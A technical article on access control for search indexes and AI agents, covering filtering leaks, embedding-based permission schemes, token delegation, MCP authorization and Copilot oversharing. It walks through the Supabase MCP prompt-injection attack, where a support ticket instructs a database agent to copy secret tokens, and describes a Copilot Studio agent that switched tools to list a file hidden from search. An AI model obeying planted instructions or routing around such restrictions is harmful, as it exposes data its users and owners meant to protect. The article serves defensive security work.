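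When extra storage was limited to 10 per cent, Veda was on average 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee, depending on the dataset. On a million image embeddings, Veda's recall was at least 0.99, even when the query resembled documents the user could not read. On the same test, one version of ACORN had recall below 0.40, and another reached 0.94 to 0.97. Both research teams tested their own systems with simulated permissions, so a company should test the methods on its own data before relying on these speeds.

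Partitions also make permissions harder to change. If payroll loses access to a document, the company may have to delete a copy from one index and keep it in another. Zhong and colleagues found that HoneyBee could add a few roles without rebuilding its partitions, but as more were added, searches became slower than after a rebuild. Han and colleagues keep a shared index for users who can read more than 80 per cent of the collection.

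### What similarity scores and result counts reveal

The cosine similarity between a query q and a document d is:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The formula uses no information about other documents, so Ben can't use his own document's score to count hidden ones, as he could in Elasticsearch. A correctly filtered vector search for "falcon" usually returns ten of Ben's own documents, however remote their connection to the word, even when a keyword search would return nothing.

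But many systems now combine vector search with text search, and this hybrid approach has become standard, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It brings back the leak from word frequencies if the text part uses BM25 over a shared index. PostgreSQL's built-in text ranking avoids this leak because it uses no statistics from the whole collection, but extensions that add BM25 may reintroduce it.

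Hybrid search can also leak information when it combines the two lists. A common formula gives a document 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each list. If the application ranks all documents before filtering and shows the points, Ben can work out that his document was seventh in a list, below six hidden ones.

Post-filtering leaks information about hidden documents through the number of results, even without hybrid search. Suppose an engine takes the 40 nearest candidates and then removes the forbidden ones. Ben adds 40 slightly different notes about falcon and asks for 40 results. If no hidden document is closer to his query than his notes are, he gets all 40 back. If six are closer, they take six of the places and are then removed, so he gets 34. By changing the wording of his notes, he could count the hidden documents at different distances from a subject. This follows from the order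 of the steps, though an approximate index would make the count less exact.

An iterative scan would fill Ben's list again, but it would take longer if many forbidden documents were close to the query, so response times could reveal something about those documents. In the tests by Amanbayev and colleagues, the speed of ordinary graph searches hardly depended on how many documents passed the filter, so any such leak would come mainly from methods that adapt to the filter. The tests were designed to compare the speed of systems, and they don't show whether a user could detect the difference over a busy network.

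If Ben can write his own SQL, he has easier methods. The command `explain analyze` runs a query and reports how many rows the filter removed, so on an exact search it can show him the number 960. PostgreSQL leaves this command available under row-level security, whereas Elasticsearch disables its similar profiling feature for users under document-level security. Any user can normally also read an estimate of the total number of rows in PostgreSQL's system tables. An application that offers only a fixed search function avoids both leaks.

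### Encoding permissions in the embeddings

Row-level security does not protect documents from the company that hosts the database, whose administrators can bypass it. Some researchers have therefore tried to build permissions into the embeddings. A trusted server holds a secret key for each policy, such as "engineering" or "payroll", and transforms every embedding before sending it to the database. It transforms Ben's query with the engineering key, so engineering documents remain close to the query and others become more distant.

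Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three published mechanisms:

- **Trans-RAG** rotates the embeddings differently for each policy, then adds noise and a slight distortion. After unrelated rotations in hundreds of dimensions, embeddings from different policies are nearly at right angles to each other.
- **Key-parametrised augmentation** uses one secret rotation for all policies and adds a large extra coordinate that differs between them.
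- **Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE)** shuffles the coordinates with a key and adds noise, while roughly preserving which of two distances is larger.

The effect of an extra coordinate is easy to calculate. Let M be its size, and let c be the original similarity of a query and a document. After the server scales the embeddings back to length one, the new similarity is:

same policy: (c + M²) / (1 + M²)

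different policies: c′ / (1 + M²)

Here c′ is the similarity of the two rotated embeddings without the extra coordinates. Both c and c′ lie between −1 and 1, so with M = 2, Ben's query scores between 0.6 and 1 for engineering documents and between −0.2 and 0.2 for payroll documents. Every document under the same policy ranks above every other document whenever M² exceeds 2.

M can also be too large. When M was a billion, the differences between documents became too small for the computer to represent, and recall under cosine similarity fell to 0.02. The figure of a billion came from the mechanism's published code, which uses a different distance measure. Setting M to 1,000 worked well.

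Nouyep and colleagues tested 360 queries on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86 per cent of results were forbidden. Each access-control mechanism they tested kept all forbidden documents out of the results. Recall was the same as with an ordinary filter applied before ranking, so the mechanisms enforced the policies as well as that filter but no better.

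These mechanisms rank forbidden documents lower but do not remove them. If Ben asks for 50 results and there are only 40 engineering documents, the last ten will come from other policies unless the server also sets a minimum score or filters the results. The test did not cover this case because it had 400 documents per policy. A document that belongs to two policies also needs two transformed embeddings, much like a document in two role partitions.

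Nouyep and colleagues then considered two attackers. The first is a curious hosting provider, which can see the stored embeddings but has no keys. The second is a curious user who is enrolled in one policy and wants to read embeddings from another. This user also has pairs of original and transformed embeddings from the target policy, which the researchers assume the provider supplied.

With enough pairs, the user can estimate the secret transformation by least squares, a standard method for fitting a formula to data. Against all three mechanisms, between 200 and 400 pairs were enough to recover embeddings that reproduced at least 80 per cent of the original top-ten results. Larger embeddings gave no more protection, because most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. For embeddings with 1,024 numbers, 291 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Adding noise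 made the recovered embeddings less accurate but did not clearly increase the number of pairs the user needed.

An attacker who recovers an embedding still has to turn it into a readable document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes attacks that reconstruct the original data from embeddings. If Ben had helped to write a few hundred payroll documents and the provider gave him their stored versions, he might learn something about the other payroll documents.

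The user can also forge a query for the other policy if they can send it to the database without going through the trusted server. This took 500 pairs against Trans-RAG and DCPE for embeddings with 384 numbers, and 1,200 to 1,800 for those with 1,024. Key-parametrised augmentation was much weaker because its rotation is the same for every policy. Ben could learn the rotation from 200 to 300 pairs of his own engineering embeddings and would then need only one pair from payroll.

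The hosting provider can find out which documents belong together without any pairs. Nouyep and colleagues ran an ordinary clustering program on the stored embeddings, and its groups matched the policies almost perfectly. If the six falcon documents had their own policy, the provider could see a group of six and notice when it grew, but couldn't tell what the documents were about. The transformation doesn't hide this grouping, but an ordinary filter also reveals it to the provider.

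The attacks on the transformation are less realistic than those on ranking scores, because the attacker needs the provider's help or similar access. They still show that a transformed embedding should not be treated as safely encrypted. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the server change the keys regularly and sign each transformed query so that the database can reject forgeries, but they have not tested either measure. They know of no commercial product that uses the implementations they attacked.

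## Whose identity reaches the index: Azure AI Search and the Supabase database agent

Role queries and row-level security give Ben the right documents only if the engine can identify him as the person searching. When he searches through a chat assistant or an agent, the engine may receive only the program's own login. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's hosted search service, supports two ways to handle this. With a string filter, the application sends the service the groups to filter by. With a token check, the application passes on Ben's token, a signed proof of identity he received at login, and the service builds the filter itself.

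### One request through each design

With a string filter, Ben's search for "release" looks like this, where `group_ids` is the list of groups stored with each document:

```json
{
  "search": "release",
  "filter": "group_ids/any(g:search.in(g, 'engineering'))"
}
```

Microsoft points out that this filtering involves no authentication, because the group name is "just a string". If a bug puts "payroll" in Ben's filter, he gets the payroll group's documents.

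For a token check, the application sends two credentials and no filter:

```http
POST /indexes/company-docs/docs/search?api-version=2026-05-01-preview
Authorization: Bearer <application's token>
x-ms-query-source-authorization: <Ben's token>

{ "search": "release" }
```

According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the service reads Ben's identifier from his token and fetches his groups from Microsoft Graph, an interface to the company's directory. It then builds a filter and adds it to any filter already in the query.

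| | String filter | Token check |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds Ben's groups | The application | The search service |
| Who writes the filter | The application | The search service |
| Which documents pass | Those that list one of the strings sent | Those that list Ben or one of his groups, or come from a storage container he may read |
| If a programmer forgets the filter or the token | All 1,000 documents are searchable | Only documents open to everyone are searchable |
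| If the group lookup fails | Depends on the application's code | The service returns an error and no partial results |

The safe result for a forgotten token is fairly new. In two preview versions from 2025, an application that logged in with a service key but sent no user token received all documents, just as it would if it forgot a string filter. Moving the filter into the engine was therefore not enough to protect documents from this mistake. Microsoft changed this behavior in November 2025 for every version that supports the feature.

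Administrators can still bypass the filter to find out why a document is missing from somebody's results. A request with the header `x-ms-enable-elevated-read: true` can return every document if the caller has the "Search Index Data Contributor" role or a special permission. An application that only searches can use the weaker "Reader" role instead, which matters for agents because a model that can write its own web requests could add the header.

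Both designs add a filter to the query, so a token check prevents mistakes in choosing that filter, but nothing in its design changes which documents the engine uses to compute word weights.

### Release status, stale permissions and limits

In Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026, only the string filter is generally available. All three kinds of token check are in preview. They cover files in Azure storage, SharePoint documents, and sensitivity labels from Purview, Microsoft's data-governance product. Preview features have no service-level agreement, and Microsoft warns that some never reach general release. A stable version of the interface in April 2026 made "knowledge bases", which agents use to search several sources, generally available, but document-level permissions for them stayed in preview. A company that needs a supported feature, or whose permissions come from a non-Microsoft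 system, still has to use the string filter.

The token check is also only as current as the permissions in the index, which a program called the indexer copies there along with the documents. If an administrator removes the engineering group's access to a SharePoint document at noon and the indexer next runs at midnight, Ben can still find the document for another twelve hours. A string filter has the same delay if a nightly job fills its group field.

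Microsoft's overview contradicts itself on permissions that a document inherits from its folder or library. According to one passage, the indexer refreshes them on every successful run, but according to another, they require an explicit refresh. It is safer to assume that somebody has to request the refresh. The overview is also unclear about how soon a change of team takes effect. The service looks up Ben's groups when he searches, which suggests that leaving a group takes effect quickly, but the overview lists group membership among the changes that have to wait for synchronisation.

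The service supports at most 32 permission entries for a file in Azure Data Lake Storage and 1,000 for a SharePoint file. Microsoft says that permissions beyond the limit "may not be enforced". Entries normally grant access, so some people will probably be unable to find a file they are allowed to read. If 40 people each have their own entry on a storage file, at least eight entries exceed the limit, but a group containing all 40 needs only one entry. The service also ignores SharePoint's information management policies, even those that restrict who can open a document.

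If a company splits documents into passages for vector search, each passage needs its own copy of the permissions, which is another step that somebody can forget. Microsoft warns that if the indexing process doesn't copy a document's sensitivity label to its passages, the service does not filter references to them. So even an engine that derives the filter from a valid token can fail to filter restricted text if the company set up the index incorrectly.

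### A support ticket that gave orders to a database agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to other systems. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that runs a database query, and an MCP client, such as the code editor Cursor, lets a model call them. Supabase develops an MCP server for its databases. In 2025, General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, showed how a customer could use this server to get secret data.

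According to the security company Pomerium, the demonstration used a support system with three database roles. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer's agent in Cursor used `service_role`, the service credential that bypasses row-level security.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the main parts of the attack, which worked like this:

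1. The attacker filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. They told it to read the table `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets.
3. The agent read the planted text, followed it, and copied the secret tokens into the table of support messages.
4. The attacker opened the ticket and read them.

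The row-level security policy was correct. PostgreSQL would have denied the attacker or a support worker access to `integration_tokens`, but the agent's role was exempt from the policy. The attacker's last step was to read a message that now contained another table's data. The policy allowed this because customers may read the messages on their own tickets, and it does not check where a message's contents came from.

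The attacker's ticket page failed the view consistency test even though the policies contained no errors. Stricter policies for customers or support staff would have made no difference, because PostgreSQL never received their identities with the agent's queries.

Willison attributes such attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Here, one MCP server provided all three. Read-only mode, which Supabase's documentation already recommended, would have prevented the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. The agent could still have read them, and if it had a second tool, such as email, it might have sent them another way.

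### Supabase's response

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that connecting an agent to live data without further safeguards can leak the data. It disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying that the protections "remain fully enforced", but acknowledges that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Both statements are true, but row-level security does not protect a company's data from an agent that uses an exempt role. Supabase also reported that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

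Supabase's developers had already tried to make the model resist planted instructions. They wrapped query results in warnings, tested these warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company also recommends that people approve each tool call, but expects them to tire of checking.

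Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. For companies that run the whole system themselves, it suggests CaMeL, a design that separates the model that reads untrusted text from the one that controls the tools.

The advice had changed little by 2026. Supabase tells developers not to give the MCP server to their customers, because it operates with the developer's permissions. Read-only mode and limiting the server to a single project are still options in the server's URL. Supabase's dashboard fills them in, but a developer who leaves out the project option gives the server access to every project in the account, according to Supabase. Supabase had planned access tokens with narrower permissions, but in its 2026 guide it still tells developers who register their own client to request write access to everything available.

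A separate server connects an application's own users to the database through PostgREST, Supabase's web interface to the database. Supabase presented this server as a way to reuse existing row-level security policies. If Ben's login token reaches the database this way, the policy applies to his agent as it does to him.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

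Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the debugging output file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

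In Hardy's view, the fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. He does not blame the code that wrote the output or the lack of a check on file names. A list of forbidden names would need an update whenever somebody added a sensitive file, and some customers might have good reasons to write to that directory.

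Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold another for the statistics. Naming the billing file would then have no effect, because a name alone doesn't grant the right to use a file.

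A search agent with a service credential has the same weakness. Ben supplies a question, the company supplies access to all 1,000 documents, and the engine can't determine whether Ben's authority or the company's justifies a given search. But the agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler took instructions only from the person running it, while the agent also took them from a ticket written by a stranger.

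Using the person's own rights would solve Ben's case but not the developer's. A developer who administers the database may be entitled to read every table, so an agent with the developer's rights could still have copied the tokens. Listing tickets needed only the rights of the support role. If the agent had connected with that role, its query on `integration_tokens` would have failed. Hardy's capabilities could narrow the agent's rights further, for example by giving it a tool that can only open one ticket.

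### Exchanging Ben's token for a narrower one

An agent could pass Ben's login token straight to the index, but that token may also give access to his email and calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to exchange it for a more limited token. The standard extends OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages.

The agent sends Ben's token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and names the index it wants to search. It can add a token that identifies the agent itself. The server checks both and decides whether this agent may act for Ben. It may then issue a token with contents like these:

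```json
{
  "sub": "ben",
  "aud": "company-search",
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent" }
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is Ben, so the engine can apply his filter. The audience, `aud`, is the one service meant to accept the token, and `act` identifies the agent acting for him. Jones and colleagues call this "delegation". If the token leaves out the agent, they call it "impersonation", because the index can't distinguish the agent from Ben. Either kind of token gives Ben his 40 documents, but with delegation, the log can also show which searches he typed and which an agent made.

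The request has to be narrow to be useful, because an agent that asks for several permissions at several services is asking for all of those permissions at each service. If it needs to read and write tickets but only read documents, a single token for both permissions and both services would also let it write documents. A separate token exchange for each service avoids this.

Exchanging a token doesn't link the new one to the old one. If an administrator cancels Ben's login, a token the agent obtained a minute earlier may keep working until it expires. In an example by Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute, so this period is short. They also warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the program asking for the exchange, a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

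### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (version of 28 July 2026) makes authorization optional. Its rules cover servers that clients reach over the web, while a server running on the user's own computer takes its credentials from the local environment. If a developer has stored a service credential there, the agent uses it.

Where the authorization rules apply, a client must name the MCP server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens issued for other services, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from passing on the client's token. The server needs a separate token to call another system, such as a search index.

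This prevents a careless or malicious server from reusing Ben's token elsewhere, but it doesn't ensure that his identity reaches the index. The protocol allows the MCP server either to exchange his token for one that still names him or to use its own service credential, in which case the index receives only the server's identity. A company that wants the search engine to enforce per-user filters therefore has to check both the connection to the MCP server and the connection from it to the index.

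Under the rules, clients should also start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses a call. The new request should include those already granted, so that the agent can finish its other work. Over a long task, an agent's token therefore tends to gain permissions and seldom loses any. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, considers such requests important for agents that keep running after the user has left, and notes that the new version mostly applies established OAuth practice.

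An extension moves part of the access decision to the company's identity provider, the service where Ben logs in each morning. According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the provider signs a short-lived statement that this user may reach this MCP server through this client, and the client exchanges it for a token. The statement's format comes from a draft internet standard, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on MCP, describes the extension itself as stable and says that access can follow employees' existing roles and groups. The extension controls whether Ben may use the search server, but the index must still select his 40 documents.

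### API keys and run-as requests in Elasticsearch

Elastic's Agent Builder provides tools for agents. Elastic says these tools run requests "with the privileges of the current user or API key" by default. If Ben chats with an agent under his own login, his role query should therefore limit the agent's searches to his 40 documents. But the agent can do more than search, because Elastic gives every agent built-in tools that call the web interfaces of Elasticsearch and Kibana with the same privileges. When an administrator tries out an agent, it therefore runs with administrator rights.

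An API key inherits its creator's privileges, according to Elastic's glossary, but the creator can narrow them. In one of Elastic's examples, a key for an agent client expires after 30 days and can read only indexes whose names begin with `customer-`. If an administrator creates a key without such limits and puts it into a company-wide chat assistant, Ben can search with the administrator's rights.

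Elasticsearch also supports run-as requests, in which one account submits a search in another user's name. The application logs in with its own account and adds the header `es-security-runas-user: ben`. Elasticsearch checks that the account may act for Ben, then runs the search with Ben's roles. A suitable role for the application could look like this:

```json
{
  "cluster": [],
  "indices": [],
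  "run_as": ["ben", "carol"]
}
```

The role grants no access to any index, so if a programmer forgets the header, the search fails instead of returning documents from all 1,000, much as Azure's token check now returns only public documents. However, Elasticsearch does not check the application's claim that Ben is there. Anyone who steals the application's password can therefore search as Ben or Carol, whereas a token exchange also requires a token from the user. The application's code should set the header, because a model that could choose it might follow a planted instruction to search as Carol.

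### Agents that run on a schedule

Suppose Ben wants an agent to summarise new engineering documents at 2 a.m. every night. He isn't there to log in, and his daytime token has expired.

One solution is a refresh token, which a program can trade for new access tokens without involving the user. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue one for such cases. MCP clients can also request one, but under the Model Context Protocol they should not assume they will get it. With a refresh token, the agent can continue to act as Ben, and the engine can apply his current permissions each night. Elastic's version, an OAuth connection, lapses after 30 or more days without use, so an agent that writes a quarterly report would have to ask Ben to reconnect.

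The other common solution is an API key, which Elastic suggests for scheduled scripts that run without a person signing in. But a key has a copy of its owner's permissions from when it was created, like the keys behind Kibana's alert rules. If Ben loses a role in June, a key he created in May still has that role's permissions. An expiry date limits the problem, but a report that depends on the key stops arriving when the key expires.

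Running the agent as Ben makes little sense if the report is for a whole department. The agent would find documents that some of his colleagues aren't allowed to read, and it would stop working when he left the company. An account for the agent itself is easier to manage, provided that it can read only what every recipient is allowed to read.

### Agents shared by a team

Elastic compares two ways to connect a team's agents to its MCP server. With a shared API key, everyone searches with the same permissions. With OAuth, which Elastic offers in its serverless product, each person consents separately and searches with their own current permissions. An administrator can also revoke one person's OAuth connection without affecting the others.

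OAuth is clearly better if only the person who asks a question reads the answer, but it isn't enough in a group chat. Suppose Ben can read 40 documents, his colleague Dana can read 60, and 25 of these are the same. If Ben asks a question and the agent searches with his rights, Dana also sees the answer, which may use any of the 15 documents that he can read and she can't. To avoid exposing either person's documents to the other, the agent would have to search only the 25 they share. With ten people in the chat, they might share very few documents.

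None of the mechanisms described so far computes this overlap automatically. A token with Ben as its subject identifies who asked but not who will read the answer. A simpler rule is that agents in group chats search only documents open to the whole group and send Ben anything else privately.

An agent's activity log also needs protection. Agent Builder can store traces, which record what its agents did, in Elasticsearch. Elastic warns that anyone who can read the traces can read every user's traces, so a support engineer with access might see what the payroll team's agent found.

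### Chains of agents

Ben may ask a planning agent, which calls a research agent, which calls the index. Since MCP forbids servers to pass tokens on, each step needs a new one. With token exchange, the final token can still have Ben as its subject and list the agents in nested `act` entries:

```json
{
  "sub": "ben",
  "aud": "company-search",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
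  }
}
```

Under the standard, the index may base its decision only on Ben and the research agent, and the planning agent is listed only for the record. A company that trusts the research agent but not everything that might call it has to enforce that distinction before the request reaches the index.

The user's identity also fails to reach the index if one agent in the chain uses a service credential. When the research agent logs in to the index as itself, the index can't apply Ben's filter, even if the planning agent handled his token carefully.

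Cancelled access can also last longer when agents exchange tokens in a chain. Suppose each token is valid for an hour and each exchange happens a minute before the old token expires. Ben's token lasts from 9:00 to 10:00, the planning agent's from 9:59 to 10:59, and the research agent's from 10:58 to 11:58. If an administrator disables Ben's login at 9:30, the research agent might still have access until 11:58, almost two and a half hours later. The authorization server can prevent this by giving each new token the same expiry time as the first. Changes to the permissions in the index are less affected because the engine applies them regardless of the token's age.

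Agents from different companies make this harder. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards offer the necessary parts but no consistent way to represent, across several kinds of token, an agent acting for a person. The document is an individual proposal from April 2026, not an agreed standard.

Many companies would struggle to reconstruct such a chain afterwards. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84 per cent said they could see how their AI systems access data, but only 49 per cent could audit every action an agent takes. Only a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other control.

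### Checks by an external authorization service

All these remedies require an index that can apply Ben's permissions once it receives his identity. If the index can't do this, the agent's search tool can query it with a service credential, then use an external authorization service such as OpenFGA to check which results Ben may see.

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* shows how such a service can represent nested folders:

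```text
type folder
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define viewer: [user]
    define can_view: viewer or can_view from parent
```

If the same rule applies to documents, anyone who can view a folder can view everything below it. An administrator can then give Ben access to a folder of 500 documents by recording one relation. If each indexed document stored its own permissions, the company might have to update 500 entries and wait for the next synchronisation. OpenFGA can also consider a document's classification, the user's region or, unlike Elasticsearch's role queries, the time of day.

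Agents also benefit because all their tools can check permissions with the same service. If Ben's agent searches Elasticsearch, a PostgreSQL database and a file store, the company can keep one set of rules instead of translating them into three policy languages. OpenFGA also describes permissions for a single task, which let an agent take a specific action without permanent access. Such a permission is closer to Hardy's capabilities than a token that covers everything Ben can read.

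Permissions have to be copied from systems such as SharePoint, and OpenFGA's checks are only as current as its copy. If an agent makes 20 searches for one question and receives 30 candidates each time, OpenFGA has to check 600 results. The search tool can send each set of candidates as a batch, which reduces this to 20 requests, or it can get a list of Ben's permitted documents once and compare every set with that list. According to OpenFGA, the list takes much less work for large sets, but it becomes unwieldy for a manager who may read 400,000 documents. If OpenFGA is unavailable, the search tool has to return nothing to avoid returning unfiltered results. Checking results after the search also has the usual drawbacks of post-filtering.

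The biggest drawback is that the search index returns any document the tool requests. The permission check protects only the code paths that call it, so the call has to be in the tool's code, where the model can't skip it. If the Supabase agent's ticket search had checked permissions with OpenFGA, the attack would still have worked, because the agent had another tool that ran any SQL it wrote. An external service can replace the engine's permission rules only if the agent has no other way to use the service credential.

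## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a correct filter over permissions that are too wide

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions using an organisation's emails, chats and documents. Microsoft reported 20 million paid licences in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026), a guide for administrators.

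Unlike the Supabase agent, which used a service credential, Copilot searches with the rights of the person who asks. The index therefore receives Ben's identity, and the filter can limit him to documents he is allowed to read. But Ben may have rights that the company never meant to give him, and an attacker who can steer his Copilot can use any rights he has.

### How Copilot finds documents for a user

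When Ben types a question, Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to an organisation's emails, files and directory. A language model then writes the answer from this material. Microsoft describes Copilot's data access as "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions".

Copilot uses two kinds of index, according to Microsoft's documentation on semantic indexing. The tenant-level index covers the whole organisation and is a shared index in the sense used here. It contains text from SharePoint files and from other systems the organisation has connected. A user-level index covers one person's mailbox and the documents that person writes, comments on or shares. Searches match words and also use embeddings to match meaning.

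If the company's 1,000 documents are all in SharePoint, the tenant-level index can cover all of them, but Copilot should use only the 40 Ben can read to answer him. A question about falcon should return nothing from the six hidden documents. Microsoft doesn't specify in its description whether the filter runs before or after ranking, so the description doesn't establish view consistency. However, Copilot answers in prose without ranking scores, which would make hidden documents harder to count than they were on GitHub.

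### Oversharing: readable files that nobody used to find

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 documents are on a human resources site. Three years ago, somebody opened the site to all staff so that they could read the holiday calendar. The site now also holds a plan to close Ben's team. The filter correctly admits 100 documents for Ben instead of 40, because he has permission to read everything on the site.

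This is oversharing, where permissions are wider than the organisation intended. Copilot's answers to Ben could still pass the view consistency test, because they depend only on documents he may read. The test doesn't check whether the permissions themselves are right, so it can't detect one that somebody granted by mistake.

Ben could have found the plan before Copilot, but only if he suspected that it existed and then browsed the right site or guessed the right words. A search by meaning depends less on exact wording. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a supplier, and the search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". Ben's question about his goals for next year could match the restructuring plan in a similar way. Copilot would then read the file and put the relevant part in its answer, so Ben may learn of the plan without having looked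 for it.

A comedy sketch posted online in December 2026 shows the same thing happening to an employee named Brenda. She asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals, and it finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, asked security experts whether this could happen. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said his company had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access. He named no companies, and Zenity sells software for controlling agents, so his statement doesn't show how common such cases are.

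Bargury argues, more usefully, that organisations relied on effort to deter curious employees, but agents don't get tired or frustrated. A badly set permission can therefore do little harm for years and then become a problem as soon as the company buys Copilot.

Microsoft had the same problem with Delve, an earlier app that also brought sensitive documents to users' attention, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025). The article attributes the problem to careless permissions, usually on whole sites, and says that Copilot is even better than Delve at finding such files.

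### How common oversharing is

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey from Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365. The research firm Censuswide conducted the survey (Syskit, 2026). The 327 respondents were IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees.

About three quarters of the organisations (76 per cent) had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43 per cent of respondents said they had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying such tools. The survey also asked about specific problems:

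| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions | 41 per cent |
| Former employees' files still available to current users | 35 per cent |
| Files shared with "Everyone" | 33 per cent |
| A confirmed incident in the past two years due to wrong settings or excessive access | 39 per cent |

Syskit benefits when companies worry about their permissions, and its survey relies on respondents' accounts of their own organisations. An open site is not always a mistake, since everyone should be able to read the staff handbook. Syskit's figure of 90 per cent combines organisations that had experienced an incident with those that only suspected one. Neither that figure nor the 39 per cent is limited to incidents involving AI.

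Two other answers suggest that many companies don't know how much they overshare. Of the respondents, 83 per cent said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4 per cent could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and most would need at least a day.

*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two thirds of the organisations surveyed by CoreView, another vendor, had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data.

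Administrators who review their permissions may still find it hard to predict what Copilot will use. Employees can create a link that opens a file for everyone in the organisation. Microsoft says such a link does not put the file's contents in the tenant-level index, and that only people who open the link get the file in their own user-level index. But Office 365 IT Pros says company-wide links make information available to Copilot automatically. It is safer to assume that a company-wide link may expose the file to Copilot for anyone in the organisation.

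### Hiding a site from search

Correcting years of careless permissions takes time, so Microsoft also offers ways to hide sites in the meantime. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes one of them, Restricted Content Discovery. An administrator turns it on for one site at a time, and the site's files then stop appearing in organisation-wide search and Copilot's chat.

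Restricted Content Discovery makes users less likely to request a file, but it doesn't change who may open it. If the company applies the setting to the human resources site, Ben can still find the restructuring plan by searching within the site, and he can open it from a link or by visiting the site. The files also stay in the search index because other Microsoft tools, such as those that collect documents for legal cases, need to find them.

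The change also takes time to reach the index. Microsoft warns that this could take more than a week for a site with more than 500,000 items. Until then, Copilot may still find files that the administrator has tried to hide.

Until July 2026, the setting also exempted files that a user had recently opened, edited or shared. Microsoft (2026) then announced that these files would no longer appear in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search. It also removed the Copilot buttons from restricted sites. According to the notice, users "cannot access RCD-protected content through Copilot or search surfaces" (RCD stands for Restricted Content Discovery).

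### An agent that listed the files instead

Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov tested Restricted Content Discovery and published their results in November 2026. They switched it on for a SharePoint site with two Word documents, then searched for a distinctive keyword from an account with full access to both files. *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes the test.

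The file did not appear in SharePoint search, either across the organisation or from another site, or in Copilot Chat or Copilot Search. It did appear in a search from within the site, as Microsoft documents.

The testers then put the question to an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. They had given the agent the restricted site as its source of knowledge. It worked as follows:

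1. It searched for the keyword and got no results.
2. It searched by meaning and again got no results.
3. It tried variations of the query, without success.
4. It switched to a tool called "Filter SharePoint Files by Metadata" and listed the site's files by modification date.
5. It found the restricted file in the list, analysed it and returned a summary with citations.

The agent tried another tool without being told to. The setting had worked in both searches, but the list of files didn't depend on a search for the keyword. This illustrates Bargury's point about effort, since a person might have given up after the third failed search.

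The test shows that hiding a file from one kind of search doesn't hide it from every tool an agent has. The agent did not bypass any permissions, because the account could have opened the file anyway.

The test was also small, and its conditions helped the agent. It covered one organisation and a site with only two documents, so any list of the site's files would include the right one. On a site with 10,000 files, an agent would have to open many of them or guess from their titles. The testers had also pointed the agent at the restricted site, so it did not have to find the site. Heil notes that it is unclear whether Microsoft intended this behaviour, whether agents behave the same way once their builders publish them, and how the agent fetched the file's contents.

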